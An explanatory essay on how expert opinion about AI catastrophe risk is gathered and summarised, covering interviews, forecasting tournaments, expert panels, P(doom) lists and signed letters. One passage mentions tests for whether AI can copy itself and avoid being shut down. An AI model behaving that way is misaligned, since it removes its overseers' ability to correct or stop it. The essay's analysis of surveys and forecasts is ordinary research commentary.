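Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that 12 of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Much of the doubt was about creativity. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to find the ideas harder. One doctoral student argued that even experts can't tell in advance which idea will transform a field, so it will be very difficult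 to build a model that can. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had heard many such objections over the years and seen them proved wrong.

Participants also had theories about why company researchers took an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics did. Some pointed to first-hand experience of rapid progress. Others thought that believers were more likely to leave universities for companies, or that companies exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics face pressure too, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Researchers could separate some of these explanations by interviewing people shortly before they moved from a university to a company and again a year later. If the movers already believed in an intelligence explosion before they left, that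 would suggest that believers are more likely to move. If they came to believe in it afterwards, either the evidence or the company culture could have persuaded them.

The study included seven current employees of leading companies and nine academics, too few to measure the size of the difference. Suppose six of the seven employees and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path to automated research. Even if company researchers and academics in general were equally likely to see one, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

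Field concludes that the researchers "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible" (AI that keeps improving itself). But by the paper's count, two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea. Recording small exceptions like this is one of the main reasons to hold interviews.

### How much 25 interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to find out which opinions exist. If a share *p* of a field holds some view, and a researcher interviews *n* people chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them holds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a view held by 10% of the field and 25 interviews, this is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A view held by 2% would have about a 40% chance of turning up in 25 interviews, and about an 86% chance in 97.

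Research interviews give only a rough idea of how common an opinion is. If 20 people in a random sample of 25 agree, the true share could plausibly be between about 61% and 91%. Estimating a share of around 80% to within five percentage points would take about 250 interviews, which is more than most teams could manage.

Even the range of 61% to 91% overstates the study's precision, because the sample wasn't random. Asking participants to suggest others who might disagree with them is a good way to collect a variety of arguments, but it makes it impossible to calculate how likely any given researcher was to be included. The team says it makes no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

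### Gates's interviews in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, came closer to a random sample in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers, of whom 92 came from a random selection of papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML the year before and five came from recommendations. Researchers could still self-select by declining the invitation, but Gates didn't pick them for having written about AI risk.

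The interviews in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) were partly an attempt to persuade. Gates laid out reasons for concern about long-term risks and asked for reactions. One argument was that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Of the 95 people who responded to it, 55 accepted the argument at some point and 58 rejected it at some point. At least 18 therefore did both within an hour, where a questionnaire would have recorded a single answer from each. Those who rejected the argument often said that ordinary AI development would solve the problem, or that testing would catch faults before release.

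When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% of participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work as a result. Gates thought that people who had never considered when advanced AI might arrive revised their views most readily. Thirty participants said at some point that advanced AI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Researchers who didn't want to work on alignment gave reasons that an argument about superintelligence would do little to address. Some wanted to see the problem in existing systems first, and others had different research priorities or thought it was somebody else's job. In a later pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, 28 researchers preferred technical texts written for people in their own field to philosophical ones.

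The 51% is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Some participants might have changed their minds over those months anyway, and some may have said the conversation mattered out of politeness. Gates also thought that the relationship between interviewer and participant affects how open the discussion is, whatever the quality of the arguments, and that being noticeably friendly had helped. A friendly interviewer who thought the risk was exaggerated might have led the same 97 researchers to express more doubt about it.

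The 2022 figures are now mostly of historical interest, because Gates finished before the release of ChatGPT, but the objections researchers raised have stayed more relevant. For the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field took 42 of Gates's interviews, used Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the top nine into statements for 111 experts to rate. For example, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The interviews had shown that researchers made this argument, and the survey gave a rough idea of how many accepted it. Other ideas are too vague or intuitive for a questionnaire, and *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study based on 17 interviews with safety experts, was partly an attempt to record them.

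### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Members of a forecasting panel have to attach numbers to their arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them, specialists with specialists and superforecasters with superforecasters. The organisers later brought the two groups together. Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments.

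The organisers paid for good forecasts, which is difficult when the outcome may not be known until 2100. For forecasts beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what others will say. A participant might put the risk at 5% but predict a median of 1% among superforecasters and 4% among experts. If the actual medians were 0.4% and 3%, her score would depend on how close her predictions were to them, and her own 5% estimate wouldn't count. The method rewards participants for understanding how others think, but it doesn't test whether the others are right.

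Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years.

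The AI experts' estimate of 3% was about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. That definition influenced the arguments, because sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody had thought of and would need to succeed only once.

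Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The two groups agreed more about what to do, and both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks.

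### Why debate changed so few minds

Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, did not materially change either side's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody will be able to embarrass them by checking the forecast. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. This evidence fits the explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger will come late. It also does little to explain why the superforecasters were equally stubborn.

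Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, forgetting the details in the meantime. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements properly.

Readers of the same announcement pointed out two figures in the full report that affect how far the experts' answers can be generalised. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Specialists willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably unusual, and many of these experts had already had contact with a movement that treats AI as a leading danger. The tournament's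 3% may be well considered, but it is therefore a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general believe.

### Pairing sceptics with worried forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive debate in April and May 2023 and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was very unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were seriously concerned. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the reason they disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the project's arguments were not the reason.

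The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They concentrated on events that people could check by 2030. For example, a worried forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and think there is an even chance that testers will find dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030. She might expect to raise her estimate to 25% if they do and lower it to 15% if they don't. The average of the two is still 20%, because she would already have changed her estimate if she expected the evidence to raise or lower it on average. A good crux would change estimates a lot and bring the two sides closer together.

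One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their views. The concerned group would be reassured if years went by without one. Even so, the researchers expected the best question to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. Near-term economic effects, though often debated in public, were not a strong crux for either side.

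Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned. How divided the groups appear therefore depends on the period a reporter asks about, because their estimates were fairly close for the next millennium but differed by a factor of more than 100 for this century.

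The study can't show how many experts belong to either camp, because the institute chose people for their disagreement. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to find the concerned participants. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. The sceptics may have been more conscientious, or the concerned participants may have had busier jobs, but either way the concerned group had less time to be persuaded.

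### LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe

The tournament and the paired study were single projects, whereas LEAP surveys a larger panel repeatedly. At its launch in 2025, the panel had about 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and AI policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Policy specialists were the largest expert group, making up about a third of the experts. In the first three rounds, the expert groups gave similar forecasts of AI progress, so a different mix of experts might not have changed those results much, though the groups may still disagree about catastrophe.

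In the panel's ninth round, in May and June 2026, the organisers asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years. They asked panelists to imagine different versions of 2030 to see how much the risk depends on the speed of progress. AI is a capable assistant in the slow version, and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for both, and the table compares them with the tournament's answers to nearly the same question.

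| Who gave the forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's 10% figure assumes rapid progress, so it is not an overall estimate of the risk. For example, a panelist who gave rapid progress a 25% chance, and put the risk at 10% if it happened and 2% if it didn't, would have an overall estimate of 4%. (Critics have disputed how the institute reported the panel's views on which scenario is likely.) The tournament's experts gave a higher figure, 12%, without assuming rapid progress. This could mean that experts have become less worried since 2022, but the tournament's median came from just 30 AI experts, and LEAP's panel is a different,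 broader group.

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the definition also excludes a disaster that kills 100 million. It excludes a permanent loss of control to AI if everyone survives.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected these to frighten governments into acting long before a tenth of humanity died. This disagreement is more useful to know about than the difference between 5% and 10%, because it suggests watching how governments respond to the first serious accidents.

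Panelists thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction in the tournament therefore don't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

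*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on another large panel, which used a far lower threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method. As IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains, they rated each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and revised their answers over three rounds. Anonymity protects participants from pressure by famous colleagues, although seeing other people's answers may still move their own towards the middle.

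The experts believed that if nobody acted to reduce the dangers, 18 of the 24 risks would each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). LEAP's threshold is about 800 times as many deaths, yet the headline "Experts see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" could accurately summarize either panel.

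### What the extra time costs

Panels take a lot of their members' time. The 22 people in the paired study spent about 1,200 hours on it in total, if each worked for their group's median time. The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI, at 16 minutes each, spent about 740 hours. The institute learned from the panel which arguments each side found weak and what evidence might change their minds, but the panel had less than 1% as many participants as ESPAI.

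*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the 2022 tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, while accepting that its forecasts could be wrong. The case for that view is strong if careful thought improves forecasts, because participants typically spent dozens of hours on the questions, had to defend their numbers and could earn money for doing well. But after four months, specialists and superforecasters were still about as far apart on AI as when they began, so at least one group must have thought carefully and still been badly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on questions that had already resolved, which gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts.

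Researchers could get many of the benefits of both approaches by interviewing a random sample of the people who answer a large survey. If the ESPAI team had held hour-long conversations with 50 of its respondents, it could have asked what they pictured when they read "disempowerment" and whether they would still say 5% after thinking for longer. The interviews would share any non-response bias in the survey, and some of the 50 would decline. But the team would already have everyone's survey answers, so it could check whether the people who agreed to talk were more worried than those who refused.

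## How answers become claims about what experts believe

Journalists and campaigners rarely have room for every expert's answer, so they pick one number or sentence to represent the group. Different accurate choices from the same set of answers can sound reassuring or alarming.

### Ten answers and five headlines

The numbers in this example are invented. A reporter asks ten experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, and they answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The median is 5%. The answers add up to 183, so the mean is 18.3%. Four of the ten say at least 10%, and two say zero. The reporter could defend any of these headlines:

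| Headline | What readers don't learn |
|---|---|
| "Experts put risk of AI catastrophe at 5%" | Only two of the ten gave that answer, and two others think a catastrophe is at least as likely as not. |
| "Experts see 18% chance of AI catastrophe" | Seven of the ten gave a lower number. Without the person who said 90%, the mean would be about 10%. |
| "Four in ten experts see at least a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" | The other six said 5% or less, and the four disagree with each other by up to 80 points. |
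| "One in five experts sees no risk of AI catastrophe" | Just as many experts put the risk at 50% or more. |
| "AI catastrophe 90% likely, expert warns" | Nobody else came close to 90%, and the reporter could have quoted someone who said 0%. |

The reporter also chose the cut-off in the third headline, and could have written that most experts see at least a 5% chance, since six of the ten do. People often answer in round numbers, so a small change of wording can change the count. "At least 10%" describes four of these experts, but "more than 10%" describes only three, because one answered exactly 10%.

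In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. A quarter of respondents answered 0% and 48% answered 10% or more, so only about a quarter gave an answer in between. Someone who hears only the median will probably think the respondents agreed much more than they did.

A median can also stay the same while opinion changes. Grace (2023) charted every respondent's answer in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* The share who thought an extremely bad outcome was at least 50% likely rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, but the median was 5% in both years.

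When people divide 100% among several outcomes, the medians of their answers may not add up to 100%. The 2022 respondents' medians for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. These total only 60%, so they don't form an overall forecast for the group. The means (24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14%) do add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so AI Impacts was able to add the last two and say that researchers put 31% of their combined probability on AI making the world markedly worse.

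A single number leaves out how unsure each expert is. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the total variation in forecasts, and experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for the rest.

### From a survey to a crashing aeroplane

The best-known claim about expert opinion on AI risk is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. It comes from the 2022 survey, which 17% of the invited researchers answered.

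Most Americans probably first encountered the survey finding on extinction risk from AI in a New York Times essay in March 2023. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board. It then said that a survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies, and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

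A month later the physicist Max Tegmark compared AI to an asteroid that half of all astronomers thought had at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, wrote that "half of AI researchers" gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. Later in the article, he referred to "half of all AI researchers".

| Version | Who holds the view | What they think has at least a 10% chance |
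|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' summary of the survey | 48% of respondents | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if HLMI exists |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Tegmark | Half of all AI researchers | Extinction |
| The aeroplane | Half of the engineers who built it | Death of everyone on board |

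The "half" may not have come from the 48%. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin traces it to the survey's question about people's inability to control future AI, where 81 of 162 respondents answered 10% or more. This seems likely, because Harari and colleagues described the outcome in that question's words. If so, they cited the size of the whole survey for a result that came from 162 people, and they used the question that drew the highest answers. Another 149 people answered the same question without the words about control, and their median was 5%, so fewer than half of them said 10% or more.

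Harari and colleagues also overstated the respondents' standing. AI Impacts had contacted people who had published papers at two machine learning conferences, whether or not they were at the top of the field or worked for a leading company.

Sundin also makes mistakes. He says the control question had a 4% response rate, but most respondents never saw it. To show how easily someone could spin the results the other way, he suggests the headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" But the 50% is the sum of the means for the two good outcomes, and more than half of it comes from "on balance good", which is well short of paradise.

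Comparing AI to an aeroplane or an asteroid also changes the claim. Engineers can test a plane and astronomers can calculate an orbit, so both comparisons encourage readers to treat researchers' guesses as measurements. The aeroplane comparison also suggests a risk lasting a few hours, although the survey set no date. It leaves out AI's possible benefits too, since passengers stand to gain little from one particular flight, while 20% of respondents thought an extremely good outcome from AI was at least 50% likely.

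Sundin's main objection is that nobody knew how to build a superintelligent machine. He compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This point was stronger in 2023 than it is now. By July 2026, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

There is a good case for the short version. Rounding 48% up to half is not misleading, and the airplane comparison would work just as well if 38% of the engineers gave the warning instead of 50%. Harari and colleagues also kept the words about disempowerment, even though they make the sentence clumsy. In the larger 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome of this kind. The essay's main point, that a large share of the researchers who replied thought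 a disaster quite possible, has therefore held up.

The most important qualifier that writers drop is "of respondents", because worried researchers may have been more likely than others to reply. Writers could easily restore it by saying "about half of the AI researchers who answered a 2022 survey".

AI Impacts prefers to summarize its 2023 results more cautiously, by saying that the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. This is true whichever of the three direct questions a writer uses.

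### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

A summary can also introduce errors by turning one kind of number into another. In LEAP's first round, Murphy and colleagues described three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs would still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. In the rapid scenario, AI could outcompete any software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer.

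The team then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, it wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may consider that candidate almost certain to win, not 55% likely to.

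The difference can be large or small. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability of *p*. She expects a share *a* of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens, and a share *b* to vote for it anyway if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

If a respondent expects 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it has happened and 10% to see it when it hasn't, her answer of 23% implies that she gives rapid progress a probability of only about 16%. If she expects 80% and 5% instead, the same answer implies a probability of 24%. Readers therefore can't tell whether the published 23% is close to what experts believed or well above it.

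One of the report's authors, replying to Bouchard in a personal capacity, accepted that the summary should have described the scenarios as the "best matching" ones, since reality might not fit any of them closely, but defended presenting the results as probabilities. Asking about future votes is useful because, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, the institute can count the panel's votes and reward the members who predicted them well. But that doesn't make the answer a probability. In early December 2025 the institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

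The correction can't fully repair the result, because the 23% may mix panelists' own probabilities with their predictions of the vote. If the people who wrote the question could mistake it for one about probability, some panelists probably did too. It would have been safer to ask for both numbers, since the probabilities would show what panelists believed and the institute could score the predictions.

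Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one included household robots that could load a dishwasher, and no scenario described AI barely improving. Panelists may have inferred from the lowest option what counted as a cautious forecast. The report's author answered that people who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Even if both points are true, an option can still influence people who know they can interpret it loosely. The author also said that the institute was testing LEAP for such effects.

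This was one of 18 questions, and the others don't depend on it. But anyone who used the 23% to combine LEAP's later estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress would be treating a forecast of votes as a forecast of AI progress.

### Lists of P(doom) figures

Several websites and papers list well-known people's P(doom) figures together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives figures for 12 people, ranging from 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. The median of the list is about 20%, four times ESPAI's median.

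The comparison is weak evidence of what AI researchers believe, because such lists are made up of well-known people who have given a number. The 12 include Andreessen, Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Grey and Segerie warn that the figures differ in their dates and definitions, but they print only a name and a number for each person, so readers can't adjust for these differences.

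The 46% listed for Paul Christiano comes from a 2023 post about his views on doom. It was his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave a 20% chance that most people would die in the same period. A list of existential risk estimates could use the 46%, but a list of extinction estimates should use a number no higher than 20%, because extinction is only one of the outcomes in which most people die.

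Geoffrey Hinton's entry is 10–20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the same range for human extinction, without a deadline. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) adds that he meant extinction "within the next three decades".

Hinton has given different estimates on different occasions. In December 2024, BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. He replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." When told that this was an increase, he said, "If anything." The Guardian nevertheless reported in its headline that he had shortened the odds. Earlier that year, he had told another audience that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he usually gave 10–20% to account for people he knew who thought the risk was lower.

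Both of Hinton's numbers can be sincere. One is what he concludes from the arguments, and the other is what he concludes after allowing for the chance that his colleagues are right. The adjusted number is probably the better guide for someone who can consult only Hinton, but the unadjusted one is more useful to a reader who wants to average many experts. If every expert has already moved towards the others, their final numbers will agree more closely than their independent judgements do, and the agreement will look like stronger evidence than it is.

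Risk estimates are hard to compare when they cover different periods. Axios used Hinton's figure of 10–20% over 30 years to show that influential people had held views like Evan Hubinger's for years. But Hubinger gave extinction a chance of more than 10% within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, Hinton's figure would imply about 3.5–7% over the first ten years, which is lower than Hubinger's estimate. Hinton may not think the risk is constant, and his other figure, of more than 50%, would put him much closer to Hubinger. Axios also listed Dario Amodei's 25%, but that was his estimate of the chance that things go very badly, which could include outcomes that people survive.

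Lists are useful because they attach a name to each estimate, which ESPAI can't do, and show that famous experts disagree enormously. They would be much more useful with columns for the date of the remark, the outcome, the deadline and the person's exact words.

### What a count of signatures shows

People often cite signed statements as proof of a consensus, because hundreds of respected names impress readers more than a percentage does. The standard example has become the Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Grey and Segerie quote it and note that "hundreds of AI Experts" signed it, which is accurate but leaves out how many experts there are.

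The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published a more demanding statement in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Members of the public could also sign, so the total number of signatures is not a count of experts. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) put the most eminent signatories in its headline, which is reasonable as long as readers don't assume they are typical.

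People can sign for personal reasons. One supporter, the father of a two-year-old boy, told The World that he disliked the idea of "some tech bro in San Francisco" deciding that his son would merge with machines. He was objecting to a decision nobody had voted on, and someone could share that objection while thinking extinction very unlikely.

If governments adopted the ban proposed in the 2025 statement, someone would have to decide when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe. They would need to choose which scientists to ask, what to ask them and how large a majority to require. Another list of signatures couldn't establish broad agreement, because AI companies could probably find hundreds of scientists to sign a statement that superintelligence was safe even if thousands of others disagreed.

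*Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, has a better-defined group of signatories, who are employees of leading AI companies. They want the US government to back work with other countries on ways to control how fast automated AI research advances. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on the day the statement came out, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

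The headline of Stan's article said that insiders wanted "a way to slow AI down", but the article explained that they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The letter warns that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but doesn't mention extinction. Anyone who cites it as evidence that 1,171 insiders fear extinction is attributing a belief to the signatories that they may not hold.

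The letter's signatories differed widely in their published comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google made the much milder argument that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines signed partly because the letter would help people see that others also thought coordination might be necessary.

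The count shows that at least 1,171 employees were willing to support the text in public. More may agree with it, since some people may never have seen the letter, and others may avoid signing anything or worry about their careers. The count can't be converted into a percentage, because the website doesn't give the number of people the organisers approached or the number who refused. The companies' total staff numbers wouldn't help much either, since Google and Meta employ many people whose jobs have nothing to do with AI.

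An organiser could get better evidence by asking everyone in a defined group and recording refusals. Suppose all 500 researchers at a company receive the letter. If 300 sign, 50 refuse and 150 don't answer, support is somewhere between 60% (if everyone who didn't answer disagrees) and 90% (if they all agree). That would be much stronger evidence of a consensus than 1,171 signatures when we don't know how many people were asked.

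An employer's official position affects what a signature means. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so their staff took little risk by signing, and a few may have felt their managers expected it. A signature on a letter the company opposed would be better evidence of strong feeling, though fewer people would dare to sign.

### Four questions to ask

Readers can check any claim about what experts believe by asking:

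- Who gave the answers?
- How many people answered, and out of how many?
- What exactly did someone ask them, or what text did they sign?
- How did the writer turn their answers into one claim?

Grey and Segerie write that, in a 2023 survey (ESPAI), AI researchers estimated "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". They chose the mean rather than the median, and left out how many people answered and the question's mention of disempowerment.

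A fuller version of the claim would be that, in a survey with a 15% response rate, 655 AI researchers gave human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power within 100 years a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

Interviews and signatures usually can't show what share of experts hold a view, because nobody knows how many people the reporter or organiser could have asked. Writers can still say "some researchers" or "at least 1,171 employees", but they need a known total before they can say "half" or "most".

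## How past expert predictions have compared with events

Events so far can be used to check experts' predictions about what AI can do, but not their predictions about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction before its deadline, and even then the score may reveal little about whose forecasts were better. If humanity is still here in 2100, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, whose median forecast was 3%, will have given a 97% chance to what happened, and the superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%, will have given it 99.62%. The superforecasters would score slightly better, but that would give someone who had trusted the experts little reason to change their mind.

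Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked much sooner than forecasts of catastrophe, but they bear on only part of a risk estimate. If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will be built, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it is, rapid progress might persuade her to raise the 50% to 90%. That would raise her overall risk estimate from 5% to 9%. But she still wouldn't know whether the 10% was right, because that depends on how well people can control such AI and how governments respond. A good record on capabilities is therefore a reason to trust an expert's dates, but a much weaker reason to trust her P(doom). If she has repeatedly underestimated progress, her risk estimate is probably too low, unless she has also been too pessimistic about safety.

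### Nine tasks from the 2023 survey

ESPAI's 2023 respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks would be feasible for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage the task within a year if it chose to. In their text, Grace and colleagues give dates for the three tasks that respondents thought at least 50% likely to be feasible by 2028 and the six they expected to take more than ten years. The table covers all nine, because choosing only the worst misses would be unfair.

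| Task, without further human help | When respondents gave it a 50% chance | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments | By 2028 | Done |
| Download an open language model and improve it | By 2028 | Done |
| Imitate a particular artist's new song well enough to fool experienced listeners | By 2028 | Unclear. Most people can't tell AI music from human music, but that is an easier test. |
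| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2035 | Unclear. No well-known test matches the question. |
| Replicate a published machine learning study | 2035 | At least partly done. AI can replicate some studies, but the question doesn't say how many are enough. |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not done |
| Research and write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference | 2042 | At least partly done. An AI-written paper passed peer review for a conference workshop in 2025, but workshops are less selective. |
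| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | Mostly done, though people still choose many of the problems |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Done in September 2026 |

The last task is the clearest miss. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar reward, and six were still open in the summer of 2026. The survey described a machine that receives a list of such problems and solves one "without more input from humans". OpenAI did almost exactly this. According to the company's account in Willison (2026), it set an unreleased model to work on all six, and the model had solved one about 88 hours later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, and it includes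 a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a still more famous problem about prime numbers, followed in November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. The proof fits the survey's wording less well because, as Torres notes in *No. 035* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge had guided Anthropic's Claude through months of work. The 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, are better evidence for the survey's task about theorems.

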